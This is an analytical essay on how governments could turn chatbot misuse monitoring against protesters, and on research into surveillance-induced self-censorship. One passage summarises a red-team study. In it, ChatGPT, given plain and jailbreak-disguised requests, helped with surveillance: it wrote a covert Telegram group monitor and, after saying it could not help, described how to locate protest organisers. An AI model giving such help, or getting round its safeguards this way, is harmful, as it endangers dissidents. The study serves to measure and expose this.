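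## How a state could use chatbot monitoring against protest

To use AI companies' monitoring against protesters, a government would have to bring protest within a legal category such as terrorism, get companies to look for that category, learn the names behind the accounts, stop users from finding out, and act on what it learned. China has written much of this into its rules for chatbots. The American and British governments have taken some of these steps separately, mostly without involving AI companies. Nobody has publicly documented either government using a chatbot company's misuse monitoring to pursue protesters.

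### Widening the legal category

On 25 September 2025, two weeks after the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, President Trump signed *Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence*, a memorandum better known as NSPM-7. In it, Trump attributes political violence to "sophisticated, organized campaigns". He cites Kirk's murder, two attempts on his own life and a shooting on 24 September at a facility of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports immigrants. He orders the Joint Terrorism Task Forces, FBI-led teams that include local police, to investigate the people responsible and their funders, so that police can step in before a conspiracy turns violent.

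The memorandum makes a wide range of politically motivated acts a counter-terrorism priority. These include assault and threats of violence, but also trespass, destruction of property, "civil disorder" and organised doxing (publishing people's private details so that others will harass them). Trump tells the attorney general to identify the "recurrent motivations, or other indicia" that the groups behind these acts share. He names several, including anti-capitalism, "extremism on migration, race, and gender", and hostility towards people with traditional views on family, religion and morality. The memorandum mentions social media and anonymous chat forums, but not AI.

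In December, Pam Bondi, then attorney general, turned this into instructions in *Implementing National Security Presidential Memorandum-7* (Bondi, 2025). She gave federal law enforcement agencies 14 days to start handing the FBI their files on antifa, a loose anti-fascist movement. She told the FBI to list groups "engaged in acts that may constitute domestic terrorism", publicise its tip line, and pay cash rewards for information leading to the arrest of these groups' leaders. American law defines domestic terrorism as crimes that endanger human life and appear intended to intimidate civilians or influence the government. Bondi's examples include doxing and conspiracies to destroy property, which may not endanger anyone's life. A footnote bars opening an investigation based solely on activities the First Amendment protects.

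The government denies that any of this threatens free speech. *Trump's Directive on 'Organized Political Violence' Could Lead to Increased Surveillance* (Kennard, 2025) reports that a White House spokeswoman called such claims laughable and said left-wing organisations had fuelled riots, organised attacks on officers and coordinated doxing. The Justice Department said it would prosecute "those who break the law". An apparent earlier draft of its reply also covered people who "promote" political violence, a much looser standard.

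Critics focus on the list of motives. Will Creeley of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, told Kennard that the government was listing viewpoints it disliked as grounds for a crackdown. *Enemies of the State*, a report for the campaign group Free Press (Jindia and Benavidez, 2026), accepts that NSPM-7 creates no new powers but argues that it directs existing ones at dissent.

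Brzozowski (2025), the Justice Department's former counsel for domestic terrorism, argues in *The Bondi Memo’s Quiet Rewriting of Domestic Terrorism Rules* that officials respond to whatever their superiors fund and ask about. If money, tips and progress reports all concern antifa, agents will look for antifa, regardless of the footnote. He adds that a later government could use the same system against "Christian nationalist networks" or "environmental extremists".

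Brzozowski overstates the order when he writes that Bondi asked for lists based on "ideological indicia". She asked for lists of groups engaged in certain acts. FBI guidelines, which he helped to apply, still require specific facts suggesting a crime or a threat to national security before agents open an investigation. These limits may hold in many cases, but the FBI interpreted a similar standard very loosely when it searched for information about the protesters arrested in 2020.

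A wider official category of terrorism could affect chatbot users even if no company changed its written rules. OpenAI already prohibits using its services for terrorism and for destruction of property. Suppose the campaigner who asked about chlorine now asks ChatGPT to help her group plan to chain itself to the plant's gates. A reviewer might see a minor trespass, but one who followed NSPM-7 would treat the plan as a counter-terrorism priority and could count the group's criticism of the chemical company as an anti-capitalist motive. This is an inference, since there is no public evidence that any AI company applies the memorandum's list.

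### Britain's ban on Palestine Action

The British government went further in July 2025, when it banned the protest group Palestine Action under terrorism law after activists broke into an air force base and damaged two planes. Members and supporters now face up to 14 years in prison, the same as for al-Qaida. Tobin (2026), in *UK ban on Palestine Action is challenged at top court*, reports more than 3,600 arrests linked to support for the group by June 2026, over a third of all terrorism arrests in Britain since the September 11 attacks. The number of arrests linked to the group has since passed 4,000.

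The High Court ruled the ban on Palestine Action unlawful, but the Court of Appeal reversed this in June 2026, which allowed over 700 cases to go ahead, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Over 700 cases against Palestine Action supporters set to go ahead* (2026). The Supreme Court heard a further appeal on 4 November. According to the Associated Press' *London police make arrests outside court hearing Palestine Action ban appeal* (2026), the group's lawyers said that only three of its 385 actions met the legal definition of terrorism, and only because they damaged property. The government's lawyer replied that serious property damage can be terrorism even without violence against people, and that anyone may still support Palestine and oppose Israel as long as they don't back this group.

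The government has a fair case for prosecuting people who wreck military aircraft, but most of those arrested for supporting the group had not done this, and many had only held up a sign.

Automated monitoring would be far better suited to enforcing a ban like this than to predicting violence, because it would only have to recognise statements of support, which is about as easy as recognising questions about nerve agents. A popular cause also has many more supporters than there are people planning mass murder, so false alarms would hinder a government much less.

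Typing such a statement to a chatbot is probably not an offence, since the law mainly covers encouraging other people. But someone who asks for help with the wording of a placard has told the company that they plan to protest. British law already requires social media companies to deal with posts that invite support for a banned group. Extending that duty to private chatbot conversations would need a change in the law or a very broad reading of existing law. The Supreme Court could also still overturn the ban itself.

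### Changing what the company looks for

Once the category exists, someone has to put it into the model or its filters. Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *Position* that censors can also use the methods companies use to make models refuse harmful requests. A method that stops a model from explaining how to make a bomb can also stop it from discussing a massacre, because it works regardless of who chose the forbidden subject or why.

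A company can intervene at three points. It can filter the text that a model learns from, train the finished model to prefer some answers over others, or add controls while the model is running, such as hidden instructions and classifiers.

| | Filtering the training text | Training the answers | Controls on a running model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power needed | Very high | Moderate to high | Negligible to moderate |
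| Expertise needed | High | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| How easily it can change | Moderate to difficult | Moderate | Easy |
| Effect on the model | Fundamental | Persistent | Superficial |

Misuse classifiers belong in the last column, so a government in a hurry would probably start with them. Ball and Hackemann's examples include xAI's chatbot Grok, whose political tone shifted quickly after the company apparently rewrote its hidden instructions. In another example, journalists watched a Chinese model write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal.

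Ball and Hackemann also present the case against their own view. Governments have cruder means of censorship, such as banning a foreign chatbot, and courts in democracies can stop officials from imposing political filters. Ball and Hackemann don't want companies to abandon safety work, because models without it would help criminals and endanger vulnerable users. Their evidence concerns what models refuse to say, not whether companies tell the police who asked. A classifier can be used for both refusing requests and reporting users, but reporting also requires stored flags and someone willing to hand them over.

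China already requires chatbots to filter political content. Under rules in force since August 2023, their answers must reflect "socialist core values" and must not incite subversion or harm the nation's image. According to reports cited by Ball and Hackemann, the regulator makes each company prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that its model must refuse. About half of the required refusals concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. A government chooses the entries on this list, but it is the same kind of written list that Anthropic uses for chemical weapons.

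Since January 2023, China has also required companies offering services that generate text or images to verify users' real identities, for example through a phone number or identity card. The August 2023 rules require providers to keep records and report to the authorities when they find someone using their chatbot for illegal activity. Because inciting subversion is a crime in China, that duty could cover political requests, though one can't tell from the rules alone how often companies report people for them.

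If an American government tried to copy these rules, the First Amendment would probably prevent it from dictating which political requests a chatbot refuses, and a court might treat compulsory scanning as a government search. Courts find it harder to police pressure on a company that wants government contracts.

### When a company refuses

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best test so far of whether an AI company can refuse a government demand connected with surveillance. The Pentagon started using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans" and "lethal autonomous warfare". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the later court opinion, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed officials in January 2026 to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. It says he gave Anthropic three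 days to accept such a term on 24 February, and the company refused on 26 February.

In response, Trump and Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, told all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. On 6 March, Hegseth's department ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days.

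Anthropic sued in two courts. In San Francisco, the US District Court for the Northern District of California wrote in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the government's record justifying its actions "is slim". In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the Department of War's separate decision to exclude Claude under a law on the security of government purchases. In its order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation of Claude* (2026), the court identified the "impetus" as Anthropic's refusal to authorise mass domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous warfare. On 25 September the appeals court ruled two to one for the department, finding "ample support" for the department's view that Claude posed a security risk.

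Anthropic then asked the court to reconsider, warning that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. On 20 November, when the full court had not yet decided whether to rehear the case, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would.

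The department's position has some merit. Most people would rather have Congress and the courts decide what the military may do than leave that to a supplier's terms of service. But "lawful" is a broad standard. Federal agencies can buy location records and other personal data from brokers without a warrant, as a Cato Institute analyst told Kennard, and a model like Claude could combine such records into profiles of millions of people. ACLU and CDT's *Brief as Amici Curiae in Support of Preliminary Relief* (2026), filed by the two civil liberties groups in the Washington case, argues that Anthropic's limits matter because the department and other agencies already collect so much data.

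The dispute concerned what the government could do with Claude. Nobody has reported that the Pentagon asked Anthropic to search its customers' chats or add a political target to its classifiers. The dispute still shows how much a company can lose by refusing the government, and a smaller company that depended mainly on federal contracts might well have agreed. A company could also change a classifier more quietly than a contract, because the public can't see the classifier.

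### Learning who the users are

American officials have tried repeatedly to identify people who criticise immigration enforcement online. The ACLU's *Lawsuit Alleges Sprawling Federal Grand Jury Investigation into Anonymous ICE Critics Online* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes ICE, has sent technology companies hundreds of administrative subpoenas about such critics in the past year. Trujillo (2026), in *A List of ICE Subpoenas to Tech Companies*, notes that Reddit reported 21 administrative subpoenas from DHS in the second half of 2025, some of which may have been routine.

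The early challenges went well for users. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project, which records immigration measures and related lawsuits, describes a dispute over Instagram accounts that had identified immigration officers in Los Angeles. In September 2025 a federal judge told Meta, which owns Instagram, to withhold one account holder's details until the court had ruled on the subpoena. The department withdrew the subpoena in November, so the court never decided whether it was lawful.

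The ACLU says the government then began using grand jury subpoenas. A grand jury is a panel of citizens that decides whether to bring criminal charges, but prosecutors usually issue the subpoenas themselves, without a judge reviewing them first. On 16 November 2026 the ACLU filed a class action for four anonymous users of Bluesky, X and Meta's services. The ACLU points to 35 subpoenas in an inquiry that prosecutors call "Investigation 18", and suspects there are many more. The users argue that officials began the inquiry in bad faith to gather information on dissenters and punish them for their opinions.

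The plaintiffs' posts are angry but don't describe a plan. ABC News' *ACLU seeks court order blocking Trump administration's efforts to unmask ICE critics* (2026) reports that one plaintiff responded to a shooting by writing that ICE should burn to the ground, and another, a college student, swore at the agency and at Trump. Most readers would probably take the first post as a demand to abolish the agency, just as they would understand a call to burn the tax code, but an investigator could call it a threat.

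The claim of bad faith is so far the plaintiffs' allegation, and the government has not yet answered it in court. Its written reply is due by 14 December, and Chief Judge James Boasberg will hear arguments on 6 January about whether to halt the subpoenas. DHS and the prosecutor's office didn't immediately respond to questions about the lawsuit.

No AI provider is publicly known to have received one of these subpoenas for chatbot records. Meta and X's parent company both run chatbots, but the known demands concern social media accounts. Subpoenas for chatbot records may still have gone unreported. Trujillo explains that such subpoenas usually become public only when a company tells the user, who then goes to court, or when the company mentions them in a transparency report. OpenAI reports how many government requests for account details it receives, but its totals don't distinguish fraud investigations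 from attempts to identify critics.

Chatbots are less useful than social media for identifying protesters, because officials can't see private conversations. An official who reads an anonymous post already knows what the person said and only needs a name. To find a chatbot conversation, the official would need an account to ask about, a distinctive prompt, or a company willing to search for them. Misuse monitoring can provide that search, because it flags conversations the official could not have found alone.

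### Keeping the users from finding out

Secrecy matters because most of the successful challenges began with a user who knew about the demand. Grand jury rules bind prosecutors and jurors to secrecy, but they don't normally bind the company that receives a subpoena, so it can warn the user unless a separate court order or law forbids it. OpenAI's promise to notify users would help here, and a company that broke such a promise under pressure would remove one of the few protections that have worked.

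The government needs no secrecy order when the company makes a referral. If OpenAI reports the campaigner to the FBI because her plan looks like terrorism, she has no subpoena to challenge, and no judge is involved who could tell the company to wait. She may find out only if agents visit her. A government that wanted chatbot data on protesters might therefore prefer to encourage referrals, perhaps by telling companies that it expects reports on domestic terrorism.

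In NSPM-7, Trump already tells the Treasury to guide financial institutions on filing suspicious activity reports about the funding of political violence. Neither he nor Bondi gives AI companies similar instructions, but a tip line and cash rewards are open to anyone, including an employee who reads flagged chats. Confidentiality rules and access logs should deter employees from selling this information. A company could also protect users by referring only specific threats to life, which would exclude the gate blockade regardless of how officials classified it.

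### Acting on the results

Federal agents have already acted on critics' words without an AI company's help. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project describes the case of David Streever, who sent a critical email to the acting director of ICE. He says agents came to his home and hotel and gave him a notice that he might have broken federal law and should "discontinue" his behaviour. In September 2026, Judge Rudolph Contreras found that the email was protected political speech and that the warning had probably chilled it unlawfully. He barred officials from relying on the notice or prosecuting Streever, but delayed his order for 14 days so the government could appeal.

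The government may also be keeping records on people it never charges. In February 2026, two ICE officials told Reuters that the agency had been tracking protesters in an internal database, with names, photographs, locations and number plates, to find patterns that could lead to charges. Chatbot records could add what people planned and whom they hoped to recruit, though there is no public evidence that the database contains any.

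Officers do face some danger. A Los Angeles jury convicted two activists of stalking an ICE agent they had followed home, though it acquitted them of conspiring to publish his personal information. By July 2026 the government had charged more than 550 people with assaulting federal agents, but nearly half of the roughly 400 completed cases had ended in acquittals or dropped charges, according to *New York Times* figures in the tracker. More than 90 per cent of ordinary federal prosecutions end in a conviction or guilty plea.

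Juries and judges therefore still make it harder for a government to punish people for dissent, but they do less to stop it from frightening them. Someone who spends months awaiting trial, or finds two agents at the door, has been harmed even if a court later sides with them. A government that wants to discourage protest can tolerate far more false alarms than a police force trying to stop a murder.

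### Monitoring that exposes repression

Governments also use chatbots to build their own surveillance tools, and misuse monitoring can catch them. In February 2025, OpenAI banned accounts, apparently based in China, that had used ChatGPT to debug software for finding human rights demonstrations on social media. The operators planned to send the results to Chinese authorities. They also used ChatGPT to write sales pitches and translate protest announcements. OpenAI has since exposed an account linked to Chinese law enforcement and used to target dissidents. Without this monitoring, the people under surveillance might never have learned about these operations.

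Better filters could block more requests for help with surveillance. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026) tested the free public version of ChatGPT between March and May 2026 with 110 such requests, 55 in plain language and 55 using tricks meant to get around safeguards. It gave substantial help with 33 of the plain requests and 40 of the disguised ones. When Hussain added a standard trick to the 22 plain requests that had failed, eight of them succeeded.

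Some of the answers would be directly useful against a protest movement. ChatGPT wrote a program that silently records a Telegram group, maps who talks to whom and ranks the ten most influential accounts. In another case, it said it couldn't help identify or suppress dissidents, then described how a surveillance system would combine cameras, phone records and social media to find a protest's organisers.

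The results don't measure how often ChatGPT helps with surveillance in general. Hussain chose the requests to produce a range of answers, ran each one only once in its original form, and couldn't tell which model version had replied. Some requests, such as one for a camera layout, could come from an ordinary security firm. A large intelligence agency has programmers who can write a Telegram monitor, so ChatGPT's help would matter more to a small police force or an employer trying to break a union.

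These two kinds of protection need different amounts of monitoring. A filter could block the request for the Telegram program without storing it. To discover that several accounts belonged to one surveillance project, OpenAI had to look across accounts at what people were doing and for whom. This kind of monitoring collects the most political information. Ending it entirely would protect protesters from their own government but make foreign governments' covert operations harder to find.

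Companies can also enforce misuse rules more easily against a foreign agency using ordinary accounts than against their own government. OpenAI could ban the Chinese operators in a day. When Anthropic applied its rule against mass surveillance to the Pentagon, the federal government responded by banning its products.

### Whether prediction serves autocrats well

Some political scientists doubt that AI will give autocrats the control they want. In a 2022 article, Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued that autocracies lack the free press and open criticism that could show rulers when their systems are wrong. An algorithm trained on an autocrat's assumptions may repeat them as if they were facts. Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts have argued that people who fear the state hide their opinions, so a system trained on what they say in public reveals little about what they think.

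The main evidence on the other side comes from Chinese cities. In a 2023 study, the economist Martin Beraja and colleagues found that local governments bought more facial recognition technology after unrest, and that places with more of it then had fewer protests than would otherwise be expected. But facial recognition helps police identify people already in the street, so the study provides little evidence about whether a state can predict who will join a protest.

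Private chatbot conversations could supply some of the missing data. Someone who would never criticise the government in a public post might ask a chatbot how to leave the country or whether a banned book is worth reading, as long as they believe nobody else will see the question.

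## Whether people censor themselves when monitored

Someone under an authoritarian government may stop asking a chatbot about banned books once they learn that other people can read the question. Lawyers call this a chilling effect, in which people give up lawful speech, reading or association because they fear surveillance or punishment. Monitoring could discourage dissent in this way even if no official obtained a conversation. Researchers have found mostly small chilling effects in several settings but have hardly begun to measure them among chatbot users.

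### Why people might hold back

The simplest explanation for self-censorship is fear of punishment. The US Supreme Court developed the idea in the 1950s and 1960s, when it struck down anti-communist laws that could also deter lawful speech. Legal scholars such as Frederick Schauer then built a theory in which speakers weigh the value of speaking against the risk of a penalty. Vague rules make that risk look larger, so people who aren't sure what is banned also avoid things that are allowed. The campaigner near the chemical plant may guess that OpenAI would object to a plan to block the gates. If she can't tell what else counts as "illicit activity", she may not ask about a lawful march either.

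Jonathon Penney, a Canadian legal scholar, thinks this theory assumes too much calculation by people who rarely know what the law says. Penney (2022) argued that chilling effects are mainly a form of social conformity. When people feel watched and are unsure what is acceptable, they do what they think others in their group would do, sometimes without noticing. *The Conforming Effect* (2015) had already used social psychology to make a similar case about surveillance.

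Penney's book *Chilling Effects* (2025) extends the theory. Chen (*Book review*, 2026) praises its use of several disciplines but finds it too focused on the United States. In an interview with Hendrix (*A Roadmap for Confronting the Chilling Effects of Censorship*, 2026), Penney says four conditions strengthen the effect: observation, uncertainty, a threat aimed at a particular person or group, and a powerful watcher. Monitoring by a chatbot company that can report users to the police could meet all four.

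The two theories make different predictions about narrow monitoring. A believable limit on what the company looks for should reassure people if they fear punishment, but it may have little effect if they conform because someone is watching.

A reader may avoid legal material for fear of ending up on a list, even without expecting a prosecution. Penney gives this example too, but says the older theory can't explain why people avoid legal reading. The conformity theory is also hard to test, because Penney allows that people who identify with an abusive group may become more abusive under surveillance. Unless researchers specify beforehand which group each person follows, almost any change in behaviour could count as conformity.

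### What people read after the Snowden disclosures

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed the scale of online surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Penney (2016) compared traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, including "car bomb", "jihad" and "Taliban", before and after the disclosures. The data covered 32 months and more than 81 million page views. The Washington Times (2016) reported a fall of nearly 30 per cent, while Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified* puts the fall in average views at 19.5 per cent. Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016) reports that traffic fell more for topics that survey respondents considered especially sensitive, which is consistent with readers being worried about surveillance.

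The economist Catherine Tucker and Alex Marthews studied Google searches around the same date. Their first version, whose abstract appears in beSpacific's *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, covered eleven countries and 282 search terms that independent raters had scored for sensitivity. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) called the result a small but definite change, found only in the United States, and said headlines had wildly exaggerated it. The 2017 version covered 41 countries and 523,340 observations, and found significant falls in searches that might interest a government or embarrass the searcher.

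In a before-and-after study, the effect of surveillance is hard to separate from the effects of other news. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013, two months before the disclosures, probably sent many people to articles about terrorism. If so, some of the later fall in Wikipedia traffic would have happened anyway. Comparing these articles with unrelated ones can rule out a general decline in Wikipedia's readership, but not a decline in interest in terrorism. Marthews and Tucker's study is less vulnerable to this objection because it covers a wider range of search terms. But both studies depend on the same event, so they support each other less than two studies of different events would.

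A fall in the use of one service may also mean that people moved to another. A 2020 study by Rosso and colleagues found that traffic to DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises not to track its users, rose sharply from June 2013. Some worried Google users may therefore have kept searching, but with a different company. A worried chatbot user could similarly switch to running an open-weight model on their own computer, though this takes more skill than changing search engines.

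The evidence on how long the effect lasted is mixed. Techdirt describes the dip in Google searches as short-lived, but Penney argued that the fall in Wikipedia reading had both immediate and long-term components. His data end in August 2014, so they can't show whether readers came back after that.

After the US Supreme Court removed the constitutional right to abortion in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), many women worried that prosecutors could use data from period-tracking apps. A more recent study by Penney, Danielle Citron and Alexis Shore Ingber found that Google searches about these apps and views of Wikipedia articles about them fell, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2025). Yet Newswise's *Internet search trends reflect concerns following Supreme Court health care decisions* reports that searches about abortion and contraception rose, especially in states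 likely to restrict access immediately. Frightened people may still look for information they urgently need but give up what they can do without, which often includes political reading.

### What experiments have found

Experiments avoid the problem of news cycles because they randomly assign who is reminded of surveillance. In a 2016 study, Elizabeth Stoycheff gave some of 255 Americans messages about government surveillance, showed them all a fictional Facebook post about US airstrikes against Islamic State, and measured their willingness to express an opinion about the airstrikes. Elektor Magazine's *Online Surveillance Has Chilling Effect, Study Finds* reports that people who supported or tolerated surveillance became less willing to speak when they thought they were in the minority, and more willing when they thought they were in the majority. This fits the conformity theory well. But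 the sample was small for comparing several subgroups, and people who say they would stay silent about an invented post might behave differently with a real one.

Festic, Büchi and colleagues' *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* reports a longer experiment with 827 Swiss internet users. Over six weeks in 2023, participants received up to 19 pairs of notifications and news articles on subjects such as health apps and online dating. Each time, they had a 70 per cent chance of getting a version that mentioned data collection. The researchers then asked them to share an opinion, search for information or disclose something personal. The search task partly measured behaviour, because participants had to paste in a link they had found.

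When an article mentioned data collection, people's comfort with sharing an opinion fell by 0.17 points on a five-point scale. The odds of being comfortable with a search fell by 13 per cent, and with disclosing personal information by 23 per cent. But people who happened to receive more of these articles overall were less comfortable only with searching, and that difference was weak. The effect therefore seems mostly temporary.

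The Swiss experiment may overstate the effect of surveillance itself, because some of the articles also described people protecting themselves. In one case, the control group read about abortion bans while the others read about women deleting their period-tracking apps, and readers may have copied the women's caution. The experiment may also understate the effect, because participants already lived with data collection every day and trusted the university running the study. It could only measure the effect of one more reminder.

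Evidence from Kazakhstan, an authoritarian country, is more directly political. Karpa (2026), in *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*, surveyed 5,025 people there in November 2023, less than two years after the authorities violently suppressed mass protests. Some participants read that the government might be able to access information about their online activity, others read that encryption protected their answers, and a control group read ordinary instructions. All could choose "prefer not to answer".

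The surveillance reminder increased refusals on sensitive questions by 3.3 percentage points and had no effect on a harmless question about long working hours. Most of the increase came from a question about whether protest is justified, which 28.6 per cent of the control group declined to answer, compared with about 32.6 per cent of those reminded of surveillance. The increase was 6.1 points among people who followed foreign media and 0.9 among those who didn't. Karpa suggests that better-informed people know which answers could be dangerous, though people who didn't follow foreign media may already have stayed silent so often that a reminder made little difference.

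Other studies have found little or no effect. Festic and colleagues' review includes an experiment with 500 mostly female Austrian students, in which teaching people about data collection did not significantly change their behaviour. A study of more than 7 million Facebook comments found that a German law against online hate speech slightly increased the share of deleted comments, but it found no other sign of self-censorship. After Hong Kong's national security law took effect, a survey that questioned 504 residents twice found no direct effect on political expression. Government opponents were more afraid of the law, but they responded by managing their privacy more carefully, which was associated with more political engagement.

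### Whether the harm is large

The American law professor David Sklansky argued in 2014 that there was little evidence for the popular claim that surveillance stifles thought and expression. People had continued to reveal themselves online even as data collection grew enormously. Experiments since then provide strong evidence that the effect exists, but their results are compatible with most people carrying on much as before.

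An average can also hide a large effect on a few people. In a 2024 study, Daragh Murray and colleagues interviewed people in Uganda and Zimbabwe about state surveillance. Interviewees described censoring themselves and becoming wary of whom they contacted or trusted, which makes it harder to organise politically. Such interviews can't show how common this behaviour is, and people who already expect surveillance may blame it for silence that has other causes. But they can cover changes in whom people contact, which an experiment with a Facebook post can't. Those changes matter because an opposition movement can lose far more when one organiser stops calling people than when a thousand bystanders post slightly less.

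Levy (2022), responding to Penney's article, also highlights inequality among people under surveillance. Festic and colleagues found no consistent evidence that age, gender or education changed how strongly people reacted. However, they did not test whether immigrants, religious minorities or political activists, who have the most reason to expect police attention, reacted more strongly.

Monitoring therefore probably causes little self-censorship on average, but it may have a serious effect on people who fear that the government is interested in them. A government can easily increase that fear. Penney notes that US immigration officers have told protesters they are in a database, a threat that can work whether or not the database exists. A few publicised arrests over chatbot conversations, or subpoenas aimed at government critics, might also frighten people whom no classifier has ever flagged.

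### What chatbot users withhold

Chatbot users currently seem to hold back fairly little. In DuckDuckGo's *The AI Privacy Problem* (2026), a survey of nearly 2,000 American adults, 32 per cent of AI users said they had told a chatbot something they kept from a person close to them or a professional such as a doctor. Only 25 per cent of respondents knew that courts or police could subpoena AI chats, and 43 per cent knew none of six basic facts about how companies store, review or disclose them. DuckDuckGo sells privacy tools and offers a private chatbot service, so it benefits from alarming results.

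*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that 82 per cent of 300 American ChatGPT users rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, but that users' behaviour did not match their concern. Their openness doesn't show that monitoring has little chilling effect, because people can't react to monitoring they have never heard of. They might behave differently if a friend's arrest made them aware of it.

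There is some evidence that chatbot users censor themselves when they think someone else may read their prompts. *Don't Look, But I Know You Do* (2026) studied people who share an account. Some avoided certain topics or wrote more formally because another user might see what they wrote. They were sometimes more self-conscious with close friends or siblings than with strangers who split the cost of a subscription. People might also be less embarrassed in front of a company's reviewer, who is a stranger too, but a reviewer can report them to the police.

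No one appears to have published an experiment measuring what chatbot users leave out when told that reviewers might read or report their conversations. The closest evidence comes from search engines and Wikipedia, and there are reasons to think the effect could be either larger or smaller in a chat.

A conversation usually reveals more than a search. Someone who looks up "car bomb" could be a student or a novelist, but in a chat they may explain why they want to know, under an account linked to their real name. The company can also close that person's account or make a referral. If Penney's theory is right, people should censor themselves more under this personal threat than under mass surveillance by a distant agency.

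But *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) notes that people may also open up to chatbots because they feel anonymous and free from judgement. A chatbot's friendly replies encourage people to keep writing in a way that a search page doesn't. Someone who has confided in a chatbot for months may forget a privacy notice they read at the start. The findings on search engines are therefore good evidence that chatbot users could react to monitoring, but a poor guide to how many would.

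Outsiders will also find self-censorship harder to detect with AI. Wikipedia publishes how often people view each article, and Google publishes search trends, but AI companies don't release comparable daily figures on sensitive topics. OpenAI could check whether users asked fewer questions about protest after it announced its new referral criteria, but it would have to sort conversations by political subject. Publishing only broad totals would limit the danger of that sorting.

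### People who need help

Self-censorship may do the most harm to people with violent or suicidal thoughts. Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.15 per cent of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. With 900 million users, that was over 1.35 million people a week. AJMC (2026) reports a study in which 63.3 per cent of young people who used chatbots for mental health advice had told nobody they did so. If such people stop confiding in a chatbot because they fear a police visit, there may be nobody who knows they need help.

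They have some grounds for that fear. Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) describes a Florida woman who used Claude like a diary and was arrested after a safety flag over alleged threats against a sheriff's office. Anthropic had not confirmed the case. A reader with intrusive thoughts about hurting someone may not know how their messages differ from hers.

Self-censorship isn't always harmful, however. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined 19 sets of conversations that users or their relatives considered psychologically harmful. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases. Because the sample included only conversations that had already gone wrong, this rate doesn't measure what happens in ordinary use. But some of these users might have been safer if fear of monitoring had led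 them to talk to a doctor.

Whether people would do that is unknown. They might instead say nothing to anyone, or move to a less careful chatbot. The study linking therapists' duty to warn with more homicides is a reason to worry, though it concerned people who had a therapist to confide in. *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025) recommends strong privacy by default for people who use general chatbots for mental health, with longer storage only if they choose it. This would limit what someone could later find in their chats, but wouldn't settle what the company should do about an immediate threat.

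### Whether a narrow promise would help

Suppose a company promised to look only for requests for help with mass-casualty weapons and major cyberattacks, and never to report anything else. If people mainly fear punishment, this should reassure a campaigner planning a march, because her plans would carry no risk. It would also remove much of the uncertainty about what could be reported.

A chatbot user can't see the classifier. A company that searched for political content could still promise that it didn't, and its chatbot would look the same to her. She would have to rely on the company's reputation or on people with access to the system.

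A partly believed promise could make some users more cautious. Suppose the campaigner thinks that under broad monitoring, a question about protest has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting her into trouble. If she gives the company's promise a 20 per cent chance of being true, her perceived risk falls only to 0.8 in 1,000. Her neighbour had never heard of monitoring and saw no risk. If he hears the promise and makes the same estimates, his perceived risk rises from zero to 0.8 in 1,000. Many users know little about how companies handle their chats, so people like the neighbour may outnumber people like the campaigner.

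Karpa's experiment gives some support to this pessimism, because assuring people that encryption protected their answers made no measurable difference. Karpa suggests that people react more strongly to losing privacy than to gaining it, but also that the assurance may have been less striking than the warning. Participants in Kazakhstan had good reason to distrust any such assurance, so the result doesn't show that users in a country with independent courts would ignore a promise backed by outside inspection.

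Honesty may still require companies to tell users about monitoring, even if knowing makes them more cautious. If companies kept it secret, users would still react after the first publicised arrest, and until then they would be taking risks they didn't know about.

### An experiment that could answer the question

A chatbot provider could test this by randomly assigning consenting adult users to one of four versions of its service for two months. Each version would show a short notice every week.

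| Group | What the notice tells users | What it would test |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | General information about the service, with the usual link to the privacy policy | How people behave without a prominent reminder |
| Broad monitoring | Staff may review conversations for many kinds of harm and may report threats to the police | The effect of a reminder of monitoring |
| Narrow promise | The company looks only for mass-casualty weapons and major cyberattacks | Whether a stated limit helps |
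| Verified promise | The same limit, with a published list of targets and an inspector's report | Whether outside checks make the limit believable |

All the notices would have to be true, so the provider would need to narrow its monitoring for the two groups that received a promise. It could still refuse dangerous requests from everyone. An ethics board would have to decide whether the provider could suspend referrals for two months, and might require an exception for a specific threat to someone's life. The notice would then have to mention that exception, which would make the test slightly less clean but closer to a policy a company might adopt.

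The study should mainly measure what people do. The researchers could invite every participant to discuss a few subjects with the chatbot, including a local protest, a controversial law and a neutral topic such as cooking. They could then count how many conversations each person starts or abandons. They could also offer a link to a chatbot that stores nothing, to see whether people avoid a subject altogether or discuss it there instead. Software could record the topic and length of each conversation and then delete the text, so that the study wouldn't create a new archive of political opinions.

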